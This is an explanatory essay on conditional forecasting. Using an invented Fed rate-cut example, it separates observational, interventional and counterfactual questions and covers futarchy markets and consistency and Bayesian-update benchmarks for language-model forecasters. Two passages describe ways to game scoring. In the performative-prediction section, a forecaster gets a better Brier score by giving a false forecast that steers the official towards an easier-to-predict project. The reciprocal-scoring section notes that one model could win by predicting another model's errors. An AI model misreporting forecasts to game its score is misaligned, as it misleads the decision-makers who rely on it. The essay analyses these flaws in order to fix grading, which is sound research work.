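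The trader wants an observational conditional, the probability of Y among cases in which X happens, written P(Y | X). The official needs an interventional conditional, the probability of Y if someone makes X happen from outside, written P(Y | do(X)). The cut then happens whatever state the economy is in, so it is not evidence of trouble. The historian is asking about a counterfactual, which is what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. The words "had left" show that the historian's question is counterfactual, but "if the Fed cuts" could express either the trader's question or the official's.

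Language models may tend towards the trader's reading. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) analyse a language model as a predictor that treats its prompt as an observation and infers the hidden facts most likely to have produced it. If the prompt stated that Evan Hubinger had left the San Francisco Bay Area, such a model might infer that he had moved home to family. If it also had information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer an earthquake. A model told to suppose an emergency rate cut could likewise infer that the economy is in trouble. The paper makes this argument without testing it on any model, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how well it applies to models trained further on human feedback.

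### A rate cut in a thousand economies

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the economy is weak with probability 0.4, but the public doesn't know whether it is. The Fed has better information, so it makes an emergency cut with probability 0.75 if the economy is weak and 0.25 if it is sound. In a weak economy, the chance of a recession is 0.5 with a cut and 0.6 without one. In a sound economy, it is 0.12 with a cut and 0.16 without one. The table applies these numbers to 1,000 economies.

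| State of the economy | Fed's action | Economies | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Cut | 300 | 150 |
| Weak | No cut | 100 | 60 |
| Sound | Cut | 150 | 18 |
| Sound | No cut | 450 | 72 |

Of the 1,000 economies, 300 had a recession, so the overall chance is 30%. The Fed cut rates in 450 economies, and 168 of those had a recession, or 37%. Of the 550 economies without a cut, 132 had one, or 24%. The trader should therefore worry more about a recession after hearing of a cut.

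We can answer the official by comparing what would happen if the Fed had to cut in all 1,000 economies with what would happen if it could not cut in any. If it had to cut, the 400 weak economies would have 200 recessions and the 600 sound ones 72, a total of 272, or 27.2%. If it could not, they would have 240 and 96, a total of 336, or 33.6%. Making the cut lowers the risk by about six points, although seeing one is a sign that the risk is thirteen points higher.

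### Confounding and adjustment

The two answers differ because economic weakness affects both the Fed's decision and the chance of a recession. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Two thirds of the economies with a cut were weak, but only 18% of those without one were, so comparing the two groups mostly means comparing weak economies with sound ones.

When the confounder is known, the adjustment formula removes its influence:

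P(recession | do(cut)) = P(weak) × P(recession | cut, weak) + P(sound) × P(recession | cut, sound)

The calculation divides the cases by the state of the economy and finds how often a recession followed a cut in each state. It then averages those rates, weighting each by how common its state is among all economies, which gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.272, or about 27%. The observational conditional averages the same two rates but weights them by how common each state is among economies where the Fed made a cut, which gives 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.12 ≈ 0.373, or about 37%. The two results differ only because the weights differ.

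The formula works only if nothing else links the Fed's choice to the outcome within each state. If the Fed also cuts more readily before elections, and elections affect hiring, the analyst must also group the cases by election timing. Both actions must also occur in every state. If the Fed never cuts in a sound economy, the analyst has no data on what follows a cut there. The analyst should not adjust for consequences of the cut. If cuts work by getting banks to lend more, comparing only economies with equal lending would hide the benefit.

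### One recession that followed a cut

Now take a single economy where the Fed cut rates and a recession followed. Would the recession have come without the cut?

The 34% figure for economies without a cut is not the answer, because it leaves out what we know about this case. Of the 168 economies with both a cut and a recession, 150 were weak, so there is an 89% chance that this one was. But even if we knew it was weak, we couldn't work out the answer. Half of weak economies have a recession with a cut and 60% have one without, but we don't know how many would have one in both cases.

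Three assumptions about 100 weak economies fit the figures equally well. The last column shows the answer each one leads to in the historian's case if we make the same assumption about sound economies.

| Assumption | Recession either way | Only with a cut | Only without a cut | Never | Chance this recession would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cut never causes a recession | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 100% |
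| The two outcomes are independent | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 55% |
| The outcomes overlap as little as possible | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 18% |

Forcing cuts on a random half of the economies would not show which row is right, because we would still never see the same economy both with and without a cut. The historian therefore has to assume something about how cuts work. A historian who thinks cheaper borrowing can only help will choose the first row, while one who thinks an emergency cut can frighten employers into a hiring freeze will allow that cuts caused some recessions.

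### Why real events grade these forecasts badly

Even the trader's question produces few scores, because it is void if the Fed doesn't cut rates. In the example, 100 such questions would give about 45 scores, but they would give only five if the Fed cut in one period out of twenty.

For an interventional question, nobody sees what the same economy would have done under the other choice. Tetlock (2015) gave a session on these "elusive control groups in policy debates" in *Edge Master Class 2015*.

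Grading the official's question on the cases that occur would be worse than not grading it, because the better score can go to an agent that misunderstands what cuts do. Suppose one agent gives the correct interventional answers, a 27% chance of recession with a cut and 34% without, while another gives the observational ones, 37% and 24%. Across real cases, recessions occur 37% of the time after a cut and 24% of the time without one, so the second agent gets the better Brier score, by about 0.01 per question.

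A grader could correct for this by adjusting for weakness, but only because the example identifies the weak economies. Real decision-makers often act on information that nobody records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of caseworkers, whose discretion and knowledge of their clients may never appear in administrative data. Researchers can get around this problem in two main ways, by replaying simulated worlds with and without the action or by asking for the results of randomized experiments.

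### Asking forecasters about policies directly

Another approach is to have forecasters grade each other. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) begins with a pair of questions about Covid-19 deaths in the US, one conditional on a national mask mandate and the other on no mandate. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. The difference between the two forecasts would then wrongly suggest that masks increase deaths.

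Their remedy is to ask what would happen if the government implemented the policy immediately, with everything else equal in the short run. Forecasters can then ignore the politics that might lead to a mandate and think about how masks affect the disease. "Immediately" matters because, if the mandate were a year away, forecasters would also have to predict the state of the epidemic in a year.

Karger and colleagues suggest comparing this forecast with the unconditional one, but note that the unconditional forecast already includes some chance of the policy. In the rate example, comparing 27% with 30% would show less than half of the cut's six-point benefit. Asking for a separate forecast that assumes no cut gives the full difference.

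Nobody could resolve these questions, so the researchers divided forecasters into two groups and rewarded each person for predicting the other group's median. In an experiment on questions that did resolve, forecasters paid this way were as accurate as those paid for predicting the outcome, and both were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. The researchers then used the method with superforecasters to rank 13 US government policies by their effect on Covid-19 deaths.

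The method rewards forecasters for agreeing, but their agreement reflects the truth only if they look for it. Three people who all carelessly guess zero would win the full prize. Karger and colleagues rely on forecasters with strong records, and show that if everyone knows at least one participant will make the effort, the others should too. The method would be harder to use with panels of language models, because models from different companies tend to make similar errors, so one model could win by predicting another's mistake.

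### Markets that price a condition

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that organisations use conditional prediction markets to make decisions, and he later named government by such markets "futarchy". His talk slides, *Conditional Markets*, list a Federal Reserve rate rise among the decisions such markets could inform.

One contract would pay $1 if the Fed cuts rates and there is a recession, and would refund its price if the Fed does not cut. A trader who pays x for it can expect to gain P(cut) × (P(recession | cut) − x). This is zero when x equals P(recession | cut), so the fair price is the observational conditional. The trader doesn't need to know how likely a cut is to work out that price. A second contract, refunded if the Fed does cut, would have a fair price of P(recession | no cut), which can be compared with the first.

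Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) argues for such contracts using an election in Maine. After a new scandal, the market probability that the Democrat Graham Platner would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and his party's chance of winning rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the nine-point gain by the 87-point rise suggests that replacing Platner would increase the party's chance of winning by about ten percentage points. A pair of conditional contracts could have provided this estimate continuously, even before the scandal.

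As Marginal Revolution acknowledges, the calculation assumes that the scandal affected the race only by making Platner more likely to leave. If the scandal also lost the party votes regardless of who its candidate was, replacing him was worth more than ten points. Conditional contracts would remove the need to infer the effect from one day's news, but they would still compare situations in which he left with situations in which he stayed.

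The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight makes this objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Conditional markets estimate P(Y | X), but decisions need P(Y | do(X)). In the rate example, the contracts would trade at 37 cents with a cut and 24 cents without. If the Fed followed these prices, it would leave rates alone, and the risk of recession would be 34% instead of 27%.

Dynomight also gives a business example. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have heard a rumour that the chair of its board wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may also damage the company. Traders would then expect a lower share price if Musk is fired, even though they think firing him would help. Asking about a firing next week and the share price in six months rules out a fall in that price as the cause of the firing, but the firing would still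 be evidence that the rumour is true.

### Whether the market can decide for itself

Dynomight argues that committing to whichever option the market favors also fails, even though it would keep private motives from affecting the choice. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, the coin with the higher price gets flipped, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

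Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for the contract on coin B if someone may discover, before the market closes, whether that coin always lands heads or always lands tails. If they discover that it always lands heads, the contract's price will rise, the flip will go ahead and the contract will pay. If they discover that it always lands tails, the price will collapse and the trader will get a refund, so the trader doesn't lose money when coin B is a bad choice.

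Changing the payouts cannot fix this in general. Dynomight shows that if a market cancels all bets when the final price is below some threshold, no payout rule will always make traders bid what they believe. Two traders might disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases. No payout depends on those cases, so they would bid the same amount despite their different beliefs.

Bolton Bailey turned the two coins into a real market and announced coin B's nature 24 hours before closing. Until then, traders priced B far above A. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts this result but says the bias arises when traders set a price before new information appears and someone then uses that information to decide. By the time Bailey's market closed, the information was out and the prices were right.

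Dynomight has a version in which the last price is wrong too. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that coin B's nature is revealed. If the market closes first, the fair price for coin B is about 74 cents right up to the close. Hanson agrees that prices would be badly biased in this case, and suggests holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

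In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also recommends letting people with inside information trade. In the rate example, if Fed staff could trade or the Fed published what it knew, prices would reflect whether the economy was weak. In a weak economy, the contracts would trade at 50 cents with a cut and 60 cents without one. In a sound economy, they would trade at 12 and 16 cents. In both cases, prices would correctly show that a cut lowers the risk.

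*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a market can create a confounder without any insiders. The essay imagines a market deciding whether to approve a stimulus package when a crisis may be near. Each trader knows a little about the economy. If traders expect the market to approve the package only when the news is bad, they will treat approval as a bad sign and predict a worse outcome if the package is approved. The market may then reject a package that would have helped. The seriousness of the problem depends on how much traders would learn from approval beyond what the price just before the decision had already revealed. If that price reflected everyone's information, they would learn nothing more from approval.

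The field evidence is thin. The essay cites markets that Ford ran in the 2000s on whether customers would like a proposed car feature if the company tested it. Prices were too optimistic for the weaker features, perhaps because traders assumed that Ford would test only features with some merit. But Ford may have cancelled some of these markets instead of settling them, and it changed the rules partway through, so the optimistic prices may have other explanations.

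### Choosing at random

If a coin flip decides whether the Fed cuts rates, the cut gives no information about the economy, so the observational and interventional conditionals are equal. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) generalizes this to events that unfold over time, proving that under random assignment the difference between two conditional predictions is the average causal effect.

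Hanson describes a way to do this occasionally. Before each decision, officials roll two dice. If both show a one, which happens one time in 36, they decide by coin flip. Contracts that pay only in those cases would trade at 27 cents with a cut and 34 cents without. The drawbacks are that officials would sometimes set interest rates at random and that traders would get refunds the other 35 times.

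Hanson's more modest proposal is to cancel a random 5% of an organisation's planned changes. A reader asked whether the market would also have to be conditional on the decision being random, and the rate example suggests that it would. If the Fed cancelled 5% of its cuts and a single contract covered all the economies without a cut, its price would rise only from 24.0 to 24.8 cents. A separate contract for the cancelled cuts would trade at 45 cents, compared with 37 cents for the cuts that went ahead.

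This comparison shows a benefit of eight points, although the average effect across all economies is six. Both figures are right, and they differ because the cancelled cuts come from economies where the Fed wanted to cut. Two thirds of those economies are weak, and a cut helps a weak economy more. Eight points is probably the more useful number for a Fed that is about to cut.

The parasitism essay objects that rare random choices would invite manipulation. Suppose bets on which firm should win a government contract settle only in the 1% of cases decided by coin flip, and officials follow the higher price in 80% of the rest. A bad contractor could bid up its own price and win about 79% of the time, while risking its money only 0.5% of the time. It could stake up to 158 times the contract's value before it expected to lose money. An honest trader who bet against it would rarely be paid. The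 danger seems real for small markets with rich participants, though the calculation assumes that officials keep trusting the price while one interested firm props it up.

The essay also claims that once officials act on prices, traders must go back to asking what adoption would reveal. This doesn't follow for contracts that pay only after a coin flip, because the flip reveals nothing about the economy, regardless of how officials use the price on other occasions.

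Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, provided people read them as they would any observational statistics. A benchmark of AI agents can therefore use a market price as a reference answer to the trader's question, but it can use one for the official's question only if the condition was random or the traders knew everything the decision-maker knew.

### When the forecast changes its own condition

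A forecast can also affect whether its condition comes about. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies this with causal models. It starts with a simplified epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing if a forecaster gives more than a 50% chance of many infections. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens. A forecast of 90% leads to distancing and no outbreak, while a forecast of 10% leads to an outbreak, so no single probability is correct.

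A pair of conditional forecasts solves this problem, because "many infections without distancing, few with it" stays true whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues show that, in general, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast has no influence on the outcome once the condition is known. A recession forecast conditional on the Fed's decision meets this requirement if it affects the economy only by influencing that decision, but not if it also frightens employers.

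Even when a conditional question has a correct answer, a different answer may earn a better score. Suppose an official will choose the project with the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 50% for project A and 25% for project B. If the forecaster reports these figures, the official chooses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead says 20% for A and 25% for B, the official chooses B, and the expected score improves to 0.19 because B's result is easier to predict. The false forecast for A goes undiscovered because the official never tries that project.

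Boeken and colleagues distinguish two ways for a conditional forecast to be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right about every condition that could occur after the forecast is made. It is counterfactually correct if it is right about the conditions that could not occur. The dishonest forecast is observationally correct because the 25% for B is accurate. Boeken and colleagues also prove that if the forecast can influence the condition at all, no ordinary scoring rule, including the Brier score, can guarantee even that observationally correct forecasts get the best expected score.

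They identify solutions, each of which requires more from the grader. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well the official's decision turns out, which removes the reason to steer the official towards project B. This payment rewards any probabilities that lead to the best choice, even inaccurate ones. If the grader knows that the best option beats the others by at least some margin, adding a reward for accuracy smaller than that margin makes the forecaster report the chosen option's probability correctly too.

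The grader can also subtract the part of the Brier score that no forecaster could avoid, leaving only the forecaster's own error. With at least two results for each condition that occurs, Boeken and colleagues can estimate that error without bias. The honest and dishonest forecasters would then both score zero on average, so lying would no longer improve a forecaster's score, but it would not worsen it either.

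Another method, from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, penalizes the lie by making the decision partly random. The grader divides each score by the probability that the official would choose that project, so rare choices count for more. If the official sometimes picks the less promising project, the honest forecaster's weighted score averages 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, while the dishonest forecaster's is worse, at 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53. But the grader must know those probabilities or estimate them without bias, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate is possible.

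This problem is separate from confounding, which the main results assume is absent. If the Fed relied on an AI agent's forecasts, it could face both problems. Pastcasting avoids the first, because a forecast made today cannot affect a decision the Fed made last year.

### Wording a question so that it has one reading

The recession question needs different wording for each meaning. The table uses the invented example, in which the forecaster does not know the state of the economy.

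| Meaning | Wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Suppose you learn that the Fed has chosen, for its own reasons, to make an emergency cut in January. How likely is a recession to begin between February and the end of next year? | 37% |
| Interventional | Suppose a lottery that takes no account of the economy forces the Fed to make an emergency cut in January. How likely is a recession to begin between February and the end of next year? | 27% |
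| Counterfactual | The Fed made an emergency cut in January, and a recession began in June. If it had left its rate alone in January, with everything before that unchanged, how likely is it that a recession would have begun by the end of next year? | 18% to 100%, depending on the assumptions |

The most important thing to specify is how the condition comes about. "If the Fed cuts" leaves this open. The forecaster should treat the cut as evidence if the Fed makes it "for its own reasons", but not if a lottery decides it. Adding "all else equal" works less well, because a forecaster might think lending and hiring also stay the same, which would rule out the effects the question is about. It is clearer to say that everything before the cut stays the same and everything afterwards may change in response.

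The condition should come before the outcome. Suppose a question asks whether a recession will begin within two years if the Fed cuts rates within six months. It would count a recession that began in month two and led to a cut in month four. Counting only recessions that begin after the cut prevents this, although the economy may already be weakening when the Fed acts.

Questions about effects should also describe the alternative. A cut of one percentage point could be compared with no change, a smaller cut or whatever the Fed would otherwise have done, and each comparison has a different answer. The writer should give the size and date of the cut and ask for a separate probability under each alternative.

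Finally, the writer should state how the question will be graded. For the observational version, the writer can specify that the question is void if there is no cut by the end of January. The interventional version needs an actual lottery, a simulation or another stated source for the answer. For the counterfactual version, the writer should either supply the assumption that links the two outcomes, such as "a cut never causes a recession", or ask the forecaster to state one. This is needed because two forecasters who agree on every probability in the example could still answer 18% and 100%.

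## Whether a model's conditional forecasts agree with one another

Researchers can test a conditional forecast without waiting to see whether its condition occurs, by asking the agent related questions and checking that the answers fit together. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose an agent gives a 50% chance that the Fed will make an emergency rate cut this year, and a 60% chance that a recession will follow if it does. The agent should then give a 30% chance to a cut followed by a recession, because 60% of 50% is 30%. If it gives 20% instead, at least one of its three forecasts is wrong, whatever the Fed does.

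### A bet that cannot lose

If the agent traded at its own probabilities, a bettor could take money from it without knowing anything about the economy. The table shows the bettor's gain or loss in cents. The contract in the second row refunds its price if there is no cut.

| Bet | Cut and recession | Cut, no recession | No cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $1 on "cut and recession" for 20 cents | +80 | −20 | −20 |
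| Sell $1 on "recession, if there is a cut" for 60 cents | −40 | +60 | 0 |
| Sell 60 cents on "cut" for 30 cents | −30 | −30 | +30 |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the idea into a score. They first had to limit the bettor's profit, because an agent that never changed its prices could lose the same ten cents any number of times. In their version, the price moves as the bettor trades. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The agent's score is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee, so lower is better. For the multiplication rule, it works out as

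V = −2 log(√(rs) + √((1 − r)(1 − s)))

Here r is the joint probability that the agent's other two forecasts imply, and s is the joint probability the agent states. With r = 0.3 and s = 0.2, V is about 0.013. The bettor secures this profit by moving the three forecasts to 46.2%, 53.4% and 24.7%, which satisfy the rule.

Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation. An agent scores about 0.01 if it gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, which total 110% instead of 100%. An error of the same size scores higher when a forecast is near 0% or 100%. For example, forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points off in total, but they score more than five times as much. The researchers also used a second measure, which compares the agent with an imaginary forecaster that simulates the future many times and counts how often each event happens.

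### Ten checks on the models of 2024

The researchers started with 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. They added 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o then combined the questions into logically related sets. Random pairs make absurd questions, such as what SpaceX will be worth given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%, so a model rated the pairs for relevance and the researchers kept the highest-rated ones. They used another model call to reject sets that lacked the intended logical relation.

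Each forecaster answered every question separately, so it could not adjust one answer to match another. The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. The researchers ran them without search, both with and without instructions to reason step by step. Each check used 500 sets of questions, though o1-preview answered only 50 because of its cost. These models are two years old, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

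The table gives the arbitrage results. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The last two columns show how often o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke each rule.

| Rule | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini violations, market | o1-mini violations, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
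| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | 57% |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | 63% |
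| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| The same multiplication rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |

The multiplication rule correlated more strongly with accuracy than a general knowledge exam did. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a standard test of college-level questions, correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38. But the multiplication rule's 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations, across ten checks, two measures and two sets of questions. With the second measure, its correlations were 0.87 and 0.69. The sample of forecasters was also small, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

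A check that involves a condition is not always informative. The last rule in the table uses two conditional forecasts, but its arbitrage score had almost no relation to accuracy. One possible explanation is that a forecaster that always says 50% would pass seven of the ten checks, including this one. It would fail the rule for "B but not A", and it would fail both multiplication rules because half of 50% is 25%. By the arbitrage measure, these three checks best tracked accuracy on the news questions, perhaps partly because they detect models that retreat towards 50% when they know little.

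Some violations are probably noise, since a model can answer the same question with 48% on one run and 55% on the next. Averaging several runs of each question before applying the checks would separate this noise from logical errors.

### Forcing a forecaster to be consistent

If inconsistent models forecast badly, correcting the inconsistencies might improve their forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built a system that takes a question, generates related ones, gets GPT-4o mini's forecast for each, and replaces those forecasts with the consistent set that the bettor would choose. They tried this with the rules for negation, paraphrase and the weighted average in the table's last row, and repeated the correction up to four times.

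Enforcing a rule made the forecasts more consistent on that rule, most of all for negation, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate. The corrected set is guaranteed to get a better total score than the original whatever happens, but individual forecasts in it can get worse. In the Fed example, the correction lowers the forecast chance of a cut from 50% to 46.2%, which makes that forecast worse if the Fed does cut. The other two forecasts make up the loss, but that doesn't help a user who asked only about the cut. The researchers did not try enforcing the multiplication rule, which had the closest link to accuracy.

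Consistency checks are most useful for questions that won't resolve for a long time. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028, and anyone can score a model on them now without waiting for the answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) applies the betting test to some newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, but uses only ten scenarios for each kind of violation.

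### ForecastBench's paired questions

Joint forecasts have a practical advantage over conditional ones, because they always resolve. If the Fed doesn't cut rates, "a cut and a recession" resolves No. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen et al., 2024) originally used "combination questions" for half of the 1,000 questions in each round. Each one paired two ordinary questions from the same source, and a model had to give four probabilities, for both events happening, only the first, only the second, and neither. Questions from databases had eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years ahead, so one pair could require 32 forecasts.

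The aim was to test whether the models' forecasts reflect how events are related. Whether the US stock market reaches a record high is probably unrelated to whether Spain wins the World Cup, but it is closely related to whether there is a recession. The models also forecast the two ordinary questions, A and B, separately, so dividing P(A and B) by P(A) gives their implied forecast for B given A.

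This skill is hard to detect from accuracy scores alone. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a record high, a 30% chance of a recession and a 12% chance of both. A model that treats the two events as independent will multiply the first two probabilities and forecast 18% for both. Its Brier score on the joint question will be worse by only 0.0036 on average, which is too small to distinguish from luck without a great many pairs. Checking the four answers against the separate forecasts would not expose the mistake either, because assuming independence gives consistent probabilities.

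ForecastBench appears to have dropped its combination questions in 2025. The ForecastBench team's slides for the ICLR conference (2025) still listed 500 of them per round. By October, Bastani and colleagues were describing rounds of 500 questions, half from markets and half from databases, with no combinations. More recent descriptions by Epoch AI and Good Judgment also list only those two types. Bastani and colleagues did not explain the change in their announcement of the new version. A likely reason is that the benchmark exists largely to compare models with people, and no human forecaster ever answered a combination question. Karger and colleagues had left them out of the human survey because experts' time is expensive. The near-parity with superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 is therefore not evidence about joint forecasts.

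### Changing a forecast when news arrives

A conditional forecast also commits the agent to a later forecast if the condition is met. An agent that gives a 60% chance of a recession if the Fed cuts interest rates should forecast 60% after learning only that the Fed has cut them. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule for updating, and AuditForecast applies it by multiplying odds. Researchers have tested whether models follow this rule, but they disagree about what to compare the models with.

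Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether each model's response to new evidence was consistent with its own probabilities. In one example, a speaker names a favourite author. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the name being Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the probability it gave to an admirer of each saying "I prefer reading social observers." Under Bayes' theorem, these probabilities determine how far the sentence should shift the odds towards Austen, and the researchers compared that with the actual shift. They made 6,460 comparisons per model, using base models of up to about 15 billion parameters, which had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or reason.

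The correlation between the correct and actual shifts rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 14B. But every model's forecasts shifted too little. The slope of actual shifts against correct shifts was between 0.30 and 0.48, where 1 would be correct. At 0.48, evidence that should raise a forecast from 50% to 80% would raise it only to about 66%. The correlation doesn't measure this, since a model whose forecasts always shifted half as far as they should would still have a correlation of 1.

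Measurement noise may explain some of the shortfall. The researchers calculated the probability of a whole sentence word by word, and any noise in that figure flattens the slope. The slope was also lower for less probable sentences. Chat models may do better when asked directly. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude model stated each probability in the theorem, and their final answers were mostly close to what their other stated probabilities implied.

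EvolveCast tests models with real news and uses human forecasters as the standard. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) made 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and headlines, using articles published in the week before a forecaster posted a comment. A model forecast each question without the headline and then with it, and the researchers compared the change in its forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast. They tested three small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and their ordinary counterparts.

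Yuan and colleagues' figures give little support to their claim that the models often move their forecasts in the right direction, which they pair with a second claim that the models don't move them far enough. The best model matched the crowd's direction 35% of the time, while picking at random from "up", "down" and "no change" would give 33%. When the researchers asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best model matched 49% of the time. The larger models did worse when given every headline since the question opened instead of only the latest.

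The design makes matching the crowd difficult, though. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a move from 62% to 64%, but the scoring treated even a tiny move by the crowd as a change of direction. The crowd may also have moved for reasons unrelated to the headline. The researchers converted the crowd's probabilities to a scale on which certainty counts as 73%, so the sizes of the two changes are not strictly comparable.

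### Updates that are predictable in advance

A third standard requires neither a crowd nor a known answer. A sound forecaster's updates should have no predictable direction, just as CruxBench's scoring assumes of market prices. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for it by fitting a line to many forecasts:

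change in forecast = M × starting forecast + constant

M should be zero. If it is positive, high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model's updates reinforce its initial forecasts. The researchers call this belief entrenchment.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, debates from a Reddit forum and decisions about academic papers. GPT-4o read each stage of a model's reasoning and rated how strongly it favoured Yes. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. M averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on the Reddit debates. At 0.037, the gap between forecasts of 80% and 20% grows by about two percentage points with each step of reasoning.

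The effect is small for a single step, but it can build up over a long chain. Set-ups with larger scores also had worse Brier scores. But when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 results differed significantly from zero.

A positive score may reflect entrenchment, but a model would also get one if it began with overly cautious wording and ended with a firm answer that was justified from the start. The test covers only what models do with their own reasoning, since they received no new evidence.

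### When the correct update is known

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial problems with known correct answers. In the simplest, a model sees 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and predicts the next. If it starts with no view about the bias, the correct chance of heads is (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). After 15 heads in 20 flips, that is 16/22, or 73%. The seven models tested were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers read the forecasts directly from the probabilities the models gave each answer, without any written reasoning.

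The smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. This seems to conflict with Imran and colleagues' finding that every model moved too little, but Imran and colleagues tested base models, while Samanta and colleagues tested models trained further as assistants. OpenAI reported that such training made GPT-4 much less well calibrated, and this training may also explain why the larger models went too far here.

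Another task is closer to conditional forecasting. The model sees 50 film ratings by an unknown user, works out which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of another film. The researchers measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much probability would have to move for the model's answer to match the correct one.

| Model | Error about the type of user | Error about the next rating |
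|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models were the best at identifying the user and among the worst at predicting the rating. Telling a model which user type it had judged most likely helped modestly in some cases. An agent could fail in the same way on the recession question if it correctly inferred from a rate cut that the economy is weak but didn't use that inference in its forecast.

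The comparison is a little unfair, because the models received only each type's average rating for a film, while the correct answer used the full spread of ratings. A large model that put nearly all its probability on the average would therefore score badly, and could by luck score worse than a small model that spread its probability widely because it couldn't predict the ratings well.

### Consistent and wrong

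Forecasts can pass these tests and still be wrong. Forecasts of 50%, 60% and 30% are consistent with one another, but they would be badly wrong if the Fed had no intention of cutting rates. The attempt to force consistency on GPT-4o mini showed that a forecaster can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

A forecaster can also have consistent estimates of correlations without understanding causes. In the invented example of a thousand economies, the Fed cuts rates in 45% of them, a recession follows 37% of the cuts, and both happen in 17% of the economies. An agent could state all of these figures, which pass every check, and still believe that cuts cause recessions, when in the example they prevent them. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophy paper, similarly argues that researchers can show that a language model updates successfully without explaining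 where any causal understanding would come from.

The checks can penalise an agent that understands the causes. Suppose it reads "if the Fed cuts" as a question about the effect of a cut and answers 27%, which is correct on that reading. Multiplying that by the 45% probability of a cut gives 12%, which doesn't match the agent's joint forecast of 17%. The agent looks inconsistent only because the question is poorly worded.

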